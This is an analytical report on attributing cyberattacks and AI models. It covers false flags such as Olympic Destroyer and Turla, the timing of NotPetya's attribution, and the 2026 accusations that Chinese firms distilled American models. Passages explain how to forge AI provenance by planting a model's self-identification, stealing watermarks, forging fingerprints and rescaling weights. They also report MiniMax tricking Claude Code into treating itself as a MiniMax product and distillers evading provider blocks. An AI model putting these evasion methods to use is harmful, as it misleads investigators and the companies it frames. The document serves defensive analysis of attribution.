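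In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, as alleged developers of parts of Olympic Destroyer, and connects the attack with the ban on Russian athletes competing under their flag. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment also alleges that the hackers made the code look like Lazarus's work. On the day the charges were announced, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) accused the GRU of posing as North Korean and Chinese hackers. British analysts judged with high confidence that Unit 74455 was "almost certainly" responsible. The unit is also known as Sandworm, so the resemblance to APT28 had suggested the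 right intelligence service but the wrong group within it.

### Turla's stolen tools and the "Cyber Caliphate"

Hackers can also leave a false trail by using another group's real tools. Turla is a Russian espionage group that the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* ties to the FSB security service. It broke into the systems of Iranian hackers and took their lists of victims, their passwords and the code for building their tools. It also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for back doors the Iranians had installed, and entered networks through some of the back doors it found. The NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), an advisory from Britain's cyber security agency, says the Iranians almost certainly didn't know Turla was doing this.

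An investigator who had only the malware might have blamed Iran. The NCSC and its American partners looked at who had connected to it, and when. On some victims' computers, the malware had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and a Turla address had connected to it later. Other victims' computers already had Turla's own malware, and on those every connection came from Turla.

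Framing Iran may not have been Turla's purpose. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years, and concludes that it did so only for espionage. In one campaign, Turla gave its files names similar to those used by a Pakistan-based group whose servers it had taken over, which Microsoft considers a possible attempt at disguise. Breaking into another group's systems is hard work, but Turla got intelligence in return, so any false trail took almost no extra effort.

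The attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde was a cruder deception. In April 2015 hackers who claimed to support Islamic State took its 11 channels off the air, and information about the attack appeared on a website under the name "Cyber Caliphate". By June French investigators were leaning towards blaming Russian hackers, according to The Moscow Times' *France 'Probing' Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked* (2015). The website was on the same block of internet addresses as the hacking group APT28 and used the same name server, which translates domain names into addresses. Two security companies also recognised the group's malware in a sample from the station.

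Trend Micro's Rik Ferguson thought that both Russians and real Islamic State supporters might have broken in, but a French judicial source and the security company FireEye discounted this, citing other evidence. In 2018 the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed CyberCaliphate among the names associated with the GRU. In 2025, ten years after the sabotage, the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* formally blamed the GRU for it.

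### Which clues are cheap to fake

FireEye's evidence against the Russians included a Cyrillic keyboard and activity during Moscow working hours. Those clues are much weaker than the shared servers, because a forger can fake them easily. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016), in *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*, point out that anyone can change the build time recorded in a program. A forger can therefore make the programmers appear to have worked any hours. Faking the hours of live activity takes more discipline, because the operators must work another country's hours for as long as the intrusion lasts.

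Foreign words are just as easy to plant. Cloud Atlas, a probably Russian-speaking group, used BlackBerry malware that contained Arabic text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen", and Android malware that contained Hindi characters. The group connected through hacked home routers, so most of its traffic seemed to come from South Korea. When it noticed researchers running its malware, it apparently sent them an unrelated program that looked Chinese. Such mixed clues don't implicate any one country, but investigators can waste a lot of time on them. Some of the foreign text may also have come from borrowed code.

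Servers are a better clue because they take money and effort to maintain, and even well-funded groups reuse them. A forger has to break into another group's servers to operate from them, as Turla did. The choice of victims is harder still to fake, since a spy who wants the Afghan foreign ministry's files has to attack that ministry. But several countries may want the same files, so the choice of victims may not identify the attacker.

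Forgers also have to make their clues agree with one another. Genuine clues agree without any effort because the same people, tools and places produced them all. A forger who fakes five kinds of clue creates ten pairs that might contradict each other, and doesn't know which ones an investigator will check. Whoever forged the Rich header copied it perfectly but didn't change the start-up code to match. Attackers on American banks wrote in Arabic but left a little Farsi in their code, which helped to identify them as Iranian, according to The Cipher Brief.

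A contradiction isn't always a sign of forgery, since programmers borrow code and groups share tools. The Rich header was such good evidence because an ordinary build couldn't have listed parts the program didn't contain. Investigators also don't know how many forgeries they have missed, because a completely successful false flag gets recorded as an attack by whoever it framed.

### The value of a clue that someone may have planted

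The likelihood ratio should account for the chance that a clue was forged. In an invented example, a clue has a probability of 0.60 if suspect A is responsible and 0.03 if suspect B is. The ratio is 20, which would raise even odds to a 95 percent probability that A is responsible.

Now suppose that B would plant the clue 10 percent of the time, and that otherwise it would still turn up with a probability of 0.03. Its probability if B is responsible becomes

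0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.127

and the likelihood ratio falls to

0.60 ÷ 0.127 ≈ 4.7

Even odds now lead to a probability of only 83 percent.

Finding a rarer clue barely helps. Even if the clue would never appear by accident when B is responsible, the ratio is only 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6. The value of the Lazarus header as evidence depended almost entirely on how likely someone was to copy it, though it seemed overwhelming because it appeared in no unrelated file.

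More clues of the same kind can weaken the case against A. Two clues with a ratio of 20 each give a combined ratio of 400 only if they are independent, and a forger who plants one may well plant both. If B plants both 10 percent of the time, the chance of finding both is about 0.101 if B is responsible and 0.36 (0.60 × 0.60) if A is. The combined ratio is then about 3.6, lower than for a single clue. An investigator does better to look for one clue that is hard to fake than to collect ten that are easy to fake.

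If the investigator finds that the clue was forged, it becomes evidence against B. Suppose A would plant a badly forged copy of A's header 0.5 percent of the time, and B would do so 5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of A to B is 0.1, so even odds become 10 to 1 that B was responsible. But if B stands for five groups equally able to copy the header, the forgery gives no reason to suspect one of them more than another. Kaspersky was in roughly this position in March 2018.

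### Models that name the wrong maker

The AI counterpart of a false flag is planted provenance, meaning false signs of origin in a model or its release. The simplest way to plant them is to change what the model answers when asked who made it. A developer, or anyone who wants to blame a competitor, can set that answer with a line of hidden instructions or a short round of fine-tuning.

Often, though, a model gives the wrong name without anyone intending it. A language model has no independent knowledge of its origins, so its answer reflects its training and instructions. People have posted enormous numbers of ChatGPT conversations online since late 2022, so web text used for training probably includes many passages in which a chatbot says that OpenAI made it. Training on another model's outputs can have the same effect. After its release in December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 model called itself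 ChatGPT in five of one tester's eight attempts. Google had no reason to want its Gemini model to name another company's product, but when questioned in Chinese, Gemini sometimes said it was a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found this kind of confusion in seven of them. They compared the models' outputs and concluded that the confusion came from hallucination rather than from one model copying another. The sample is small, but an error that common leaves the clue with very little value.

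Accidents and forgeries both raise the chance that a rival's model will output the wrong company's name. Suppose an anonymous model's output identifies OpenAI as the maker. To use invented numbers again, there is a 90 percent chance of this output if OpenAI made the model. If a rival made it, there is a 10 percent chance that the rival planted the name and, if it didn't, a 15 percent chance that the name appears by accident. The total probability if a rival made the model is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.235, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.235, or only about 3.8.

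When a model gives the wrong name for itself, an investigator can try to tell an accident from a deception by asking for its name many times, in different words and languages. An accidental name will often change, as it did with DeepSeek's and Google's models. A wrong name that never changes suggests that someone trained or instructed the model to give it. This isn't conclusive, because a careful forger could train a model to vary its answers.

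The documents that accompany a release are equally easy to forge. Anyone can put a false author, licence or training history on a download page, or paste into the code a company's copyright notice like the one in Huawei's Pangu code. A digital signature is much better evidence, since producing one requires the company's private key. But a missing signature doesn't clear a company, because a developer who wants to stay anonymous won't sign the release.

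### Forged watermarks and fingerprints

Some developers can mark their models' text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a person with the right key can detect. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that outsiders could query a watermarked model and learn enough about its pattern to imitate it. For less than $50, they could put a false watermark on other text or remove a real one, with an average success rate above 80 percent. Finding a company's watermark in a text therefore doesn't prove that the company's model wrote it.

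Watermarks can also spread without any intent to deceive. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on watermarked text learned to produce the watermark themselves. If an anonymous model's answers carry a company's watermark, the company may have made the model, someone may have forged the watermark, or the model may have learned it from the company's watermarked text.

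An accuser might forge the fingerprints used to show that one model was copied from another. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest accuser could design test inputs that made independently trained models look like copies, even without access to the accused model. The attacks worked against all the leading methods tested and against a commercial image-recognition service from Amazon. Most of the tests used image models, so the results may not carry over fully to language models. Still, an accused developer has good reason to insist that a neutral party choose the test inputs.

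The releaser can also imitate fingerprints that use a model's answers. Stemma looks for a model's characteristic mistakes, and a forger who trained another model on those mistakes might well pass it off as a relative of the first.

Some tests of the weights are harder to fool than others. In the Pangu dispute, the accusers measured how widely the weights in each attention matrix were spread. In many models, a forger could push these measurements towards another model's by multiplying one matrix by a constant and dividing its partner by the same constant, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. There is no sign that anyone did this with Pangu. This rescaling doesn't fool MDIR, another test of the weights. A forger can't create a match by rearranging an unrelated model either, because MDIR already allows for every possible reordering of the embedding tables.

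### What it costs to frame an AI developer

| Sign that a company made the model | What a forger would need | Closest cyber counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The name the model gives | A hidden instruction or brief fine-tuning | Foreign words in malware |
| Author, licence and description | A text editor | Build times and other metadata |
| Style and typical mistakes | Many answers from the company's model, and fine-tuning | Imitated code |
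| Watermark | Many queries to the company's model | The copied Rich header |
| Descent from unreleased weights | The company's stolen weights | Turla's use of Iranian tools |
| Digital signature | The company's private key | A stolen software certificate |

Simple forgeries are probably even easier to make in AI than in hacking. The GRU's hackers had to attack a real network before a fixed date, and seem to have made a mistake in their rush. Someone releasing a model can spend months preparing it and run every published test on it before uploading it. If the model names the wrong company, the forger can also call that an accident, since this often happens by mistake. The hackers had no such excuse, because nobody copies a Rich header by accident.

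Elaborate false flags are harder to plant in AI development than in hacking. To frame a company convincingly through its unreleased weights, a forger would have to steal them and then give away something worth far more than most hacking tools. Imitating a closed model's answers is easier, but it requires many queries, which leave payment details and other traces in the logs of the company being framed. Building on open-weight models such as Qwen or Llama is easy, but it would do little to frame Alibaba or Meta.

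The framed company may also find it hard to clear itself. If the anonymous model's weights are public, the company can compare them with its own secret weights, but outsiders can't check the result and have reason to doubt it. A neutral laboratory could run the comparison without publishing the company's weights. A finding of no match would rule out direct descent from the weights the company supplied, but the laboratory would also have to check that the company had supplied all its models.

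## Joint public attribution and how long it takes: the NotPetya case

Attribution takes time partly because investigators have to check whether someone has forged the evidence. A government then has to decide whether to accuse anyone, and may want its allies to do so on the same day. The NotPetya attack of 2017 shows how long this can take even when most people suspect the same country. Ukraine blamed Russia four days after the attack, while Britain, the United States and other allies took 233 days to do the same.

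### From the attack to the accusation

On 27 June 2017, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, a worm began disabling computers across the country. The attackers had put it into an update for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program, so victims received it from a supplier they trusted. According to SWP's *Attribution* (2021), a study by a German foreign-policy institute, the worm spread through a network by taking passwords from one computer's memory and using them to log in to others, or by breaking in with EternalBlue, a leaked American hacking tool that WannaCry had used six weeks earlier. The worm reached 65 countries and did about $10 billion of damage. The shipping company Maersk and the freight company TNT Express each estimated their losses at more than $300 million.

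The worm resembled Petya, ransomware that criminals had used since 2016. Victims saw a demand for $300 in bitcoin and a single email address to write to for recovering their files. The email provider immediately blocked the address, so victims could no longer recover their files by paying. Professional extortionists would hardly have relied on one address, and researchers later found that the worm destroyed data permanently.

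Security companies soon suspected a group that had attacked Ukraine before. On 30 June ESET connected NotPetya with hackers it called TeleBots, mainly because the attack's tools and techniques were similar to theirs. SWP considers such similarities uncertain evidence. ESET also found that the attackers had been hiding a back door in M.E.Doc updates since April.

On 1 July, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, accused Russia of the NotPetya attack. According to RFE/RL's *Ukraine Security Service Blames Russia For Recent Cyberattack*, the SBU said the same hackers had attacked Ukraine's power grid in December 2016. DW quotes the SBU as concluding that this "testifies to the involvement of the special services" of Russia. That conclusion depends on a separate claim, that Russian services were also behind the 2016 attack.

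In November 2017 the CIA concluded with "high confidence" that Russia's GRU had created NotPetya. *The Washington Post* made this public in January 2018, citing classified reports (LB.ua, *WP*, 2018). TechTarget's *CIA attributes NotPetya attacks to Russian spy agency* adds that the CIA identified the hackers' unit as the Main Centre for Special Technology. This is Unit 74455, which also attacked the Winter Olympics.

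Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the United States did the same later that day. The White House had planned to publish at the same time as London, but a school shooting in Florida delayed its statement, according to Reuters' *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* (2018). Denmark also blamed Russia within a day, and Australia published its statement on 16 February. Canada and New Zealand also joined, so all five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance took part. Carnegie Endowment staff at that week's Munich Security Conference described the governments' willingness to make such a joint accusation as a significant shift.

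### What each government claimed

The notes to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* set out the British accusation in two steps. First, analysts at the National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible", meaning a probability of at least about 95 percent. Then, "given the high confidence assessment and the broader context", the government "made the judgement" that the Kremlin was responsible. This second step was a strategic attribution, and ministers gave no probability for it.

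The White House stated that the Russian military had launched the attack as part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. It gave no confidence level, but promised "international consequences". The Australian Government (2018) blamed "Russian state sponsored actors", a broader phrase that could include hackers outside the armed forces. It based this on advice from its intelligence agencies and consultation with the Americans and British. Within days, however, Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Nations United in Blaming Russia for NotPetya* (2018) dropped this distinction and reported that all five governments had blamed the Russian military.

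None of these three governments published technical evidence with its statement. The British pointed out that the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, which fits Russia much better than it fits a gang looking for money. The NCSC's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018) also mentioned "several indicators" of a high level of planning, research and technical skill. Those would help rule out amateurs, but any capable state could have produced them.

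Russia called the accusation unfounded and part of a "Russophobic" campaign. It had earlier pointed out that the worm infected Russian computers too (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*). Those infections are weak evidence of innocence, since a worm can easily spread further than its makers intended.

This secrecy was fairly normal. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) examined 164 official attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan. Only some mentioned evidence, and only a few gave a likelihood or confidence level, so Britain was more open than most about how sure it was.

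The accusation later became more specific. Britain named the GRU in October 2018 and Unit 74455 in February 2020, and American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers in October 2020. The UK government also wrote in October 2018 that it had attributed NotPetya to the GRU in February 2018, although its February statement had named only the Russian military. The GRU is part of the military, so the change did little harm. It would matter more if a government first blamed "a Chinese AI developer" and later wrote that it had named a particular company from the start.

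### How a coalition forms

A joint accusation usually begins with one government that has better evidence than its allies. It has to persuade them without exposing an informant or a tapped network, so it may share an edited report instead of the original intelligence. The allies' agencies then compare the report with what they already know. SWP found that EU member states are reluctant to share such material because it also reveals their own capabilities. It named only six states with both the ability to attribute attacks and the political will to share information through the EU's intelligence centre.

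Ministers then have to agree whom to accuse and how precisely. Rupp and Paulus found that some statements named individuals, some named a whole country, and some gave only the name of a hacking group. Naming a unit or a person makes it harder for the accused government to deny involvement, but also increases the pressure to show evidence. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* adds that a government may withhold details because of its relationship with the country it is accusing. If allies can't agree on one text, each can publish its own, as they did with NotPetya.

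Governments making a joint attribution also need to agree on a publication date. If they insist on publishing together, they have to wait for the slowest approval process. One or two governments can instead go first and the others can endorse their statements afterwards, which is quicker but looks less united. A government can also avoid the wait by acting alone, as the United States did in September 2026, when three of its agencies published an advisory on Chinese distillation.

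*Re-ordering accountability* (2026) counts twenty joint accusations between 2015 and 2025 and distinguishes four forms: national statements issued together, endorsements by an alliance or regional body, joint technical advisories, and packages that combine an accusation with other action. Endorsements were the most common. NotPetya is closest to the national statements issued together. Estonia used a package in September 2024, when it accused GRU Unit 29155 of breaking into three of its ministries. It announced arrest warrants for three officers on the same day, timed to coincide with American charges and a technical advisory from ten countries (Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, *2024 Cyber Activity Balance*).

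A coalition makes an accusation more believable when the evidence is secret, as CFR's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* points out. How much more depends on whether its members investigated independently. Suppose an outsider thinks a competent agency is ten times as likely to accuse Russia if Russia is guilty as if it is innocent. Three independent accusations have a combined likelihood ratio of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. But if two of the agencies trusted the first, the ratio is still 10. Most coalitions are probably somewhere in between, as Australia's mixture of its own intelligence and consultation suggests. SWP found that the EU depends heavily on American and British intelligence, so 27 European signatures might add a lot of political support but little evidence.

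An accusation about an AI model could have the same weakness. If it rests on one company's account logs or one country's intelligence, the allies may have nothing to check. But if the model is open-weight, every ally can download it and repeat the lineage tests. Their agreement about its ancestor would then be stronger evidence, provided they didn't all use the same flawed test. They might still depend on one country's intelligence to identify who released it.

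### Sanctions and criminal charges

American officials had disagreed about whether to make the accusation without imposing a penalty. Reuters reported that some feared people would ask why the United States was not retaliating. Others replied that the United States also conducts covert operations it can't discuss, so the accusation needed no further explanation.

On 15 March 2018, the US Treasury cited NotPetya in new sanctions against the GRU. The EU condemned the attack in April but did not sanction Unit 74455 until 30 July 2020, more than three years after the attack. SWP doubts that travel bans and frozen accounts deter intelligence officers. It notes that Russian officers on the EU's 2020 cyber sanctions list already faced the same restrictions under another sanctions programme, so listing them again had no additional effect.

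The American indictment came on 19 October 2020, 1,210 days after NotPetya, and put the losses of just three American victims at nearly $1 billion. Prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof than ministers. Germany's federal police opened their own investigation in 2017, but according to SWP they never had enough evidence for a charge or an arrest warrant. The Americans had enough evidence to charge officers but little prospect of arresting them while they stayed in Russia.

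### The Merck insurance case

The accusation also came up in an American insurance dispute. NotPetya had damaged more than 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay. The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and the insurers argued that this exclusion applied because Western governments had blamed the Russian military.

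A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. The insurers had kept much the same wording in the exclusion for years, although they knew that states carried out cyberattacks, so Merck could reasonably read it as referring to traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian accounting-software company's customers, whether or not a government was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

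The courts therefore didn't need to decide whether Russia was responsible. Even a correct attribution would not have made NotPetya "warlike" under those policies. The same problem would arise if a contract or law penalised "dangerous AI development" without defining it, because proving who trained a model would not prove that the rule covered the training.

In response, the insurance market Lloyd's of London required that, from March 2023, many cyber policies exclude certain state-backed attacks and set out how the parties would decide who was responsible. Under model clauses written for that market, the main test was whether the government of the country containing the damaged computers had blamed another state. Until the government decided, an insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and if the government took too long, the insurer could try to prove responsibility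 with other evidence. A government that blames another state may now cost its own companies their insurance payments, which gives it another reason to hesitate.

### Whether naming Russia changed its behaviour

There is little sign that the accusation deterred Russia. In October 2019 the same unit attacked thousands of Georgian websites, according to the British and American governments. In February 2022, an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled satellite modems belonging to the American company Viasat, and Western governments again blamed Russia. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) found disruptive elements in more than 69 percent of operations by actors of Russian origin, up from 55 percent a year earlier.

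These facts don't show whether the accusations changed Russia's behaviour, because nobody knows what Russia would have done without them. The 69 percent also includes activists who overload websites for a few hours, and the war in Ukraine gave Russia new reasons for sabotage regardless of what other governments said. Russia's military hackers did not release another worm that did comparable damage worldwide in the next few years. That might show restraint, but they had other reasons to avoid releasing one. NotPetya had hit the Russian oil company Rosneft, and many organisations had since repaired the flaw that EternalBlue used.

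Naming Russia was unlikely to deter it on its own, because deterrence also depends on the penalty. By 2018 Russia could expect Western governments to identify it in a case like this, but its officers could avoid most of the penalty by staying in Russia. If the penalty is only a tenth of what a state gains from an attack, the state won't be deterred even if it is certain to be identified. Kenneth Geers, a former American intelligence official, warned Reuters at the time that threatening consequences without visible action would look like an "empty promise".

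Accusations can serve purposes other than deterrence, such as warning potential victims and giving allies a shared basis for sanctions. CFR adds that they can help clarify how states interpret international law, especially if the accusers name the rule that the attack broke. In their statements on NotPetya, Britain and the United States called the attack reckless but did not name a legal rule, so the statements did less to clarify how they interpret the law than they could have.

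### Where the 233 days went

The delay between an attack and a public accusation has four parts: detecting the attack, analysing it, deciding to publish and coordinating with allies. Victims detected NotPetya within minutes because their computers stopped working. But the attackers had already been at work for more than two months, because nobody had noticed the back door in M.E.Doc. The 233 days between the attack and the public attribution do not include that earlier period.

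The CIA reached its conclusion in November 2017, between 127 and 156 days after the attack, and the British accusation came 77 to 106 days later. That gap was between a third and almost half of the time from attack to accusation. Outsiders can't tell exactly how much of it went to deciding and how much to coordinating, and British analysts may have needed some of it to finish their own assessment. But better forensic tools would not have shortened any time ministers spent on the decision.

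*Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) describes the decision to publish an attribution as highly complex, with many trade-offs. *Strategic Publicity* (Lee, 2021) studied American attributions from 2010 to 2020 and found that relations with the accused state, domestic politics and prior accusations by private companies had no systematic effect on timing. Two case studies suggested that the working practices of the agency involved mattered more.

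The lags in other well-known cases range from less than a month to more than seven months.

| Incident | Counted from | Formal public attribution | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014, attack | 19 December 2014, United States | 25 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017, outbreak | 18 December 2017, United States | 220 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017, outbreak | 15 February 2018, Britain and United States | 233 days |
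| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020, public disclosure | 15 April 2021, United States and Britain | 123 days |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022, attack | 10 May 2022, EU, Britain and United States | 75 days |

The Sony attribution was quick partly because the FBI made it without waiting for a coalition. American intelligence had also reportedly been inside North Korean networks before the attack, so it had already done some of the analysis. The FBI published little of its evidence, and several security researchers doubted its conclusion for weeks.

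The SolarWinds attribution looks quick only because the count starts when the hack was discovered. The hackers had been sending out infected updates since March 2020, almost nine months earlier. On 5 January 2021, 23 days after the disclosure, American agencies said the culprit was "likely Russian in origin", but took another 100 days to name the SVR. Sanctions accompanied that announcement. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, notes that Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the accusation within two days.

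How long it took to attribute WannaCry depends on what counts as an accusation. The US National Security Agency had linked it to North Korea with moderate confidence by June 2017, and SWP dates a British accusation to October. The table uses the formal US announcement because several allies supported it.

The Viasat case shows that even a broad coalition can attribute an attack within eleven weeks. The EU's members had already united against Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and they had little left to lose diplomatically.

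### What the larger datasets show

The middle value in the table is 123 days, or about four months. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which follows cyber incidents recorded since 2022, finds that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, though some take 50 months or longer. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the table covers five famous cases and counts only formal accusations by governments, while the tracker also includes reports by security companies and claims of responsibility by the hackers. In the tracker, official accusations and criminal charges generally take longer.

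Bund and colleagues found that the average delay in attributing attacks on EU members had fallen since 2020. They explain this partly by closer cooperation between companies and governments, but also by ransomware gangs and activists announcing their own attacks. Such announcements shorten the average even if investigators have become no faster at identifying someone who wants to hide.

Recent averages may also be too low because, if they are grouped by year of attack, they leave out slow attributions that haven't happened yet. A count made in early 2025 can't include a four-year delay for an attack from 2024. Estonia took almost four years to make its accusation about the 2020 break-ins, and Germany waited until 2025 to blame Russia for an intrusion into its air traffic control company in August 2024. Cases in which governments choose never to name the culprit have no lag to measure, so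 the averages exclude them.

### AI releases move faster than accusations

In 2026 the leading AI developers released important models much more often than governments usually complete a joint attribution. Testers were already using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

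Suppose the developer of a dangerous model hides its identity and publishes an improved version every two months. A government would name the developer before the second version came out if attribution took as long as it did for Sony, after one new version if it took as long as for Viasat, after two for SolarWinds, and after three for NotPetya. Not every version would be a large advance, and a small anonymous developer might work more slowly than OpenAI or Google. But a government that took 233 days might well be accusing someone over a model that few people still used.

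Some steps could be quicker for AI. A public release is visible immediately, and anyone with the weights can test them against known models without waiting for a victim's permission. The later steps would probably take about as long as they did for NotPetya, since the same ministries would have to approve the accusation and consult the same allies. The ministries could do some of that work in advance by agreeing on standard wording, a common scale of likelihood and rules for sharing evidence. SWP recommends such a scale for the EU's cyber attributions.

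### When delay does the most harm

Delay is most costly if the aim is to keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading. A website can remove the original file, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Suppose half of everyone who will ever download a model does so in the first two weeks, half of the rest in the next two weeks, and so on. The share who have it after t days is then

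1 − 2^(−t ÷ 14)

This share reaches 71 percent after 25 days, the lag in the Sony case, and about 98 percent after 75 days, the lag in the Viasat case. The two-week figure is invented, but the effect is similar for any model that attracts most of its users early. These percentages understate the problem, because anyone with a copy can upload it again.

A download site can remove a model without knowing who made it, so governments should not delay an urgent removal until they have attributed the model. They could publish the model's fingerprint and a warning under a neutral label within days, much as Mandiant warned defenders about the SolarWinds hackers before it knew who they were. Governments need attribution when they want the developer to cancel the next version or explain what other copies exist, and a delay of several months could still be very harmful in those cases.

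Late attribution is more useful with a closed model, because a government that identifies the developer after 233 days can still order it to stop. Unless somebody has stolen the weights, the developer can then withdraw everyone's access within hours, although this doesn't undo the harm the model has already done.

A slow attribution does least harm when the purpose is to punish someone or establish a norm. The NotPetya indictment came more than three years after the attack and was still valid. Waiting can also improve the evidence. In October 2018, months after the Western accusations, ESET published much stronger evidence linking TeleBots to the malware used against Ukraine's power grid in 2016. A mistaken accusation would punish an innocent developer. If a government has already warned the public about a model, it can take another month to check who made it.

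## The 2026 accusations that Chinese companies distilled American models

In 2026, Anthropic and three US government agencies between them accused eight Chinese companies of secretly training models on the answers of American ones. Much like cyber investigators, the accusers grouped anonymous accounts into clusters and tied the clusters to companies. The agencies also made a judgement about the Chinese government. The published evidence is much better on whether anyone extracted the answers than on who did it or whether it was wrong.

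### Anthropic's February statement

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. It said it had high confidence in each attribution, and the evidence it described covers all three levels of the Q model.

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with Claude | Over 150,000 | Over 3.4 million | Over 13 million |
| Technical evidence | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing | Hundreds of fraudulent accounts of several types | Infrastructure indicators |
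| Operational evidence | Requests to write out reasoning and to grade answers | Requests on coding, tool use and computer vision; later attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning | Requests on coding and tool use; a rapid switch to a new Claude model |
| Link to the company | Request metadata traced to specific researchers | Request metadata matching senior staff's public profiles | Request metadata; timing that fitted the public product roadmap |

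Anthropic also cited matching IP addresses. It said that "in some cases" other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms, but it didn't say which cases.

The metadata (information that accompanies a request, apart from its text) is the best evidence of who was responsible. It resembles the reused email address that helped Mandiant identify UglyGorilla, but Mandiant showed readers the address, while Anthropic didn't say what the metadata contained. Someone could have planted a Moonshot employee's details, but would have had to send millions of requests to make the deception worthwhile. The roadmap is much weaker evidence, because Chinese developers release models so often that a burst of activity on Claude would probably come shortly before some company's launch anyway.

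DeepSeek's total is small enough to have an innocent explanation, since a team that ran a 1,000-question test on Claude 150 times would produce as many exchanges. The content of the requests is harder to explain innocently. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is useful material for training a model to reason. They also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. These last requests point to a Chinese developer, though not to DeepSeek in particular.

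Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic publicly accused MiniMax only after MiniMax had launched its model.

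### The memo and the Alibaba letter

In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all recently reported distillation by Chinese companies, and called Anthropic's account the most detailed. The White House made a similar accusation the next day in a memo by its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

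In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling its models. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext (2026), the accusation covers more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, no more than an enthusiastic programmer might send. An investigator looking at one account would probably see nothing odd, so the case depends on Anthropic having grouped the accounts correctly.

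The letter is dated 10 June, five days after the end of the period it describes. By comparison, Western governments took 233 days to blame Russia for NotPetya. Anthropic had its own logs and did not need allies to agree, so it could act faster, but it could also choose a convenient moment. It wrote the letter shortly before a Senate hearing on AI. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Anthropic was asking the government for protection against Chinese competitors at the time.

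### The September advisory and Anthropic's new figures

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. For most of the companies, it lists which American models they used and which skills they sought.

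The advisory also details the developers' methods. Chinese developers buy access through "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell American models and hide where a request came from. They share premium subscriptions among teams and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that StepFun spread its sessions across a pool of employees' accounts.

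The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies, again with high confidence. The advisory lists five of them, including Zhipu under its international name, Z.AI, but not Xiaomi or SenseTime. It also lists StepFun, which Anthropic's report does not.

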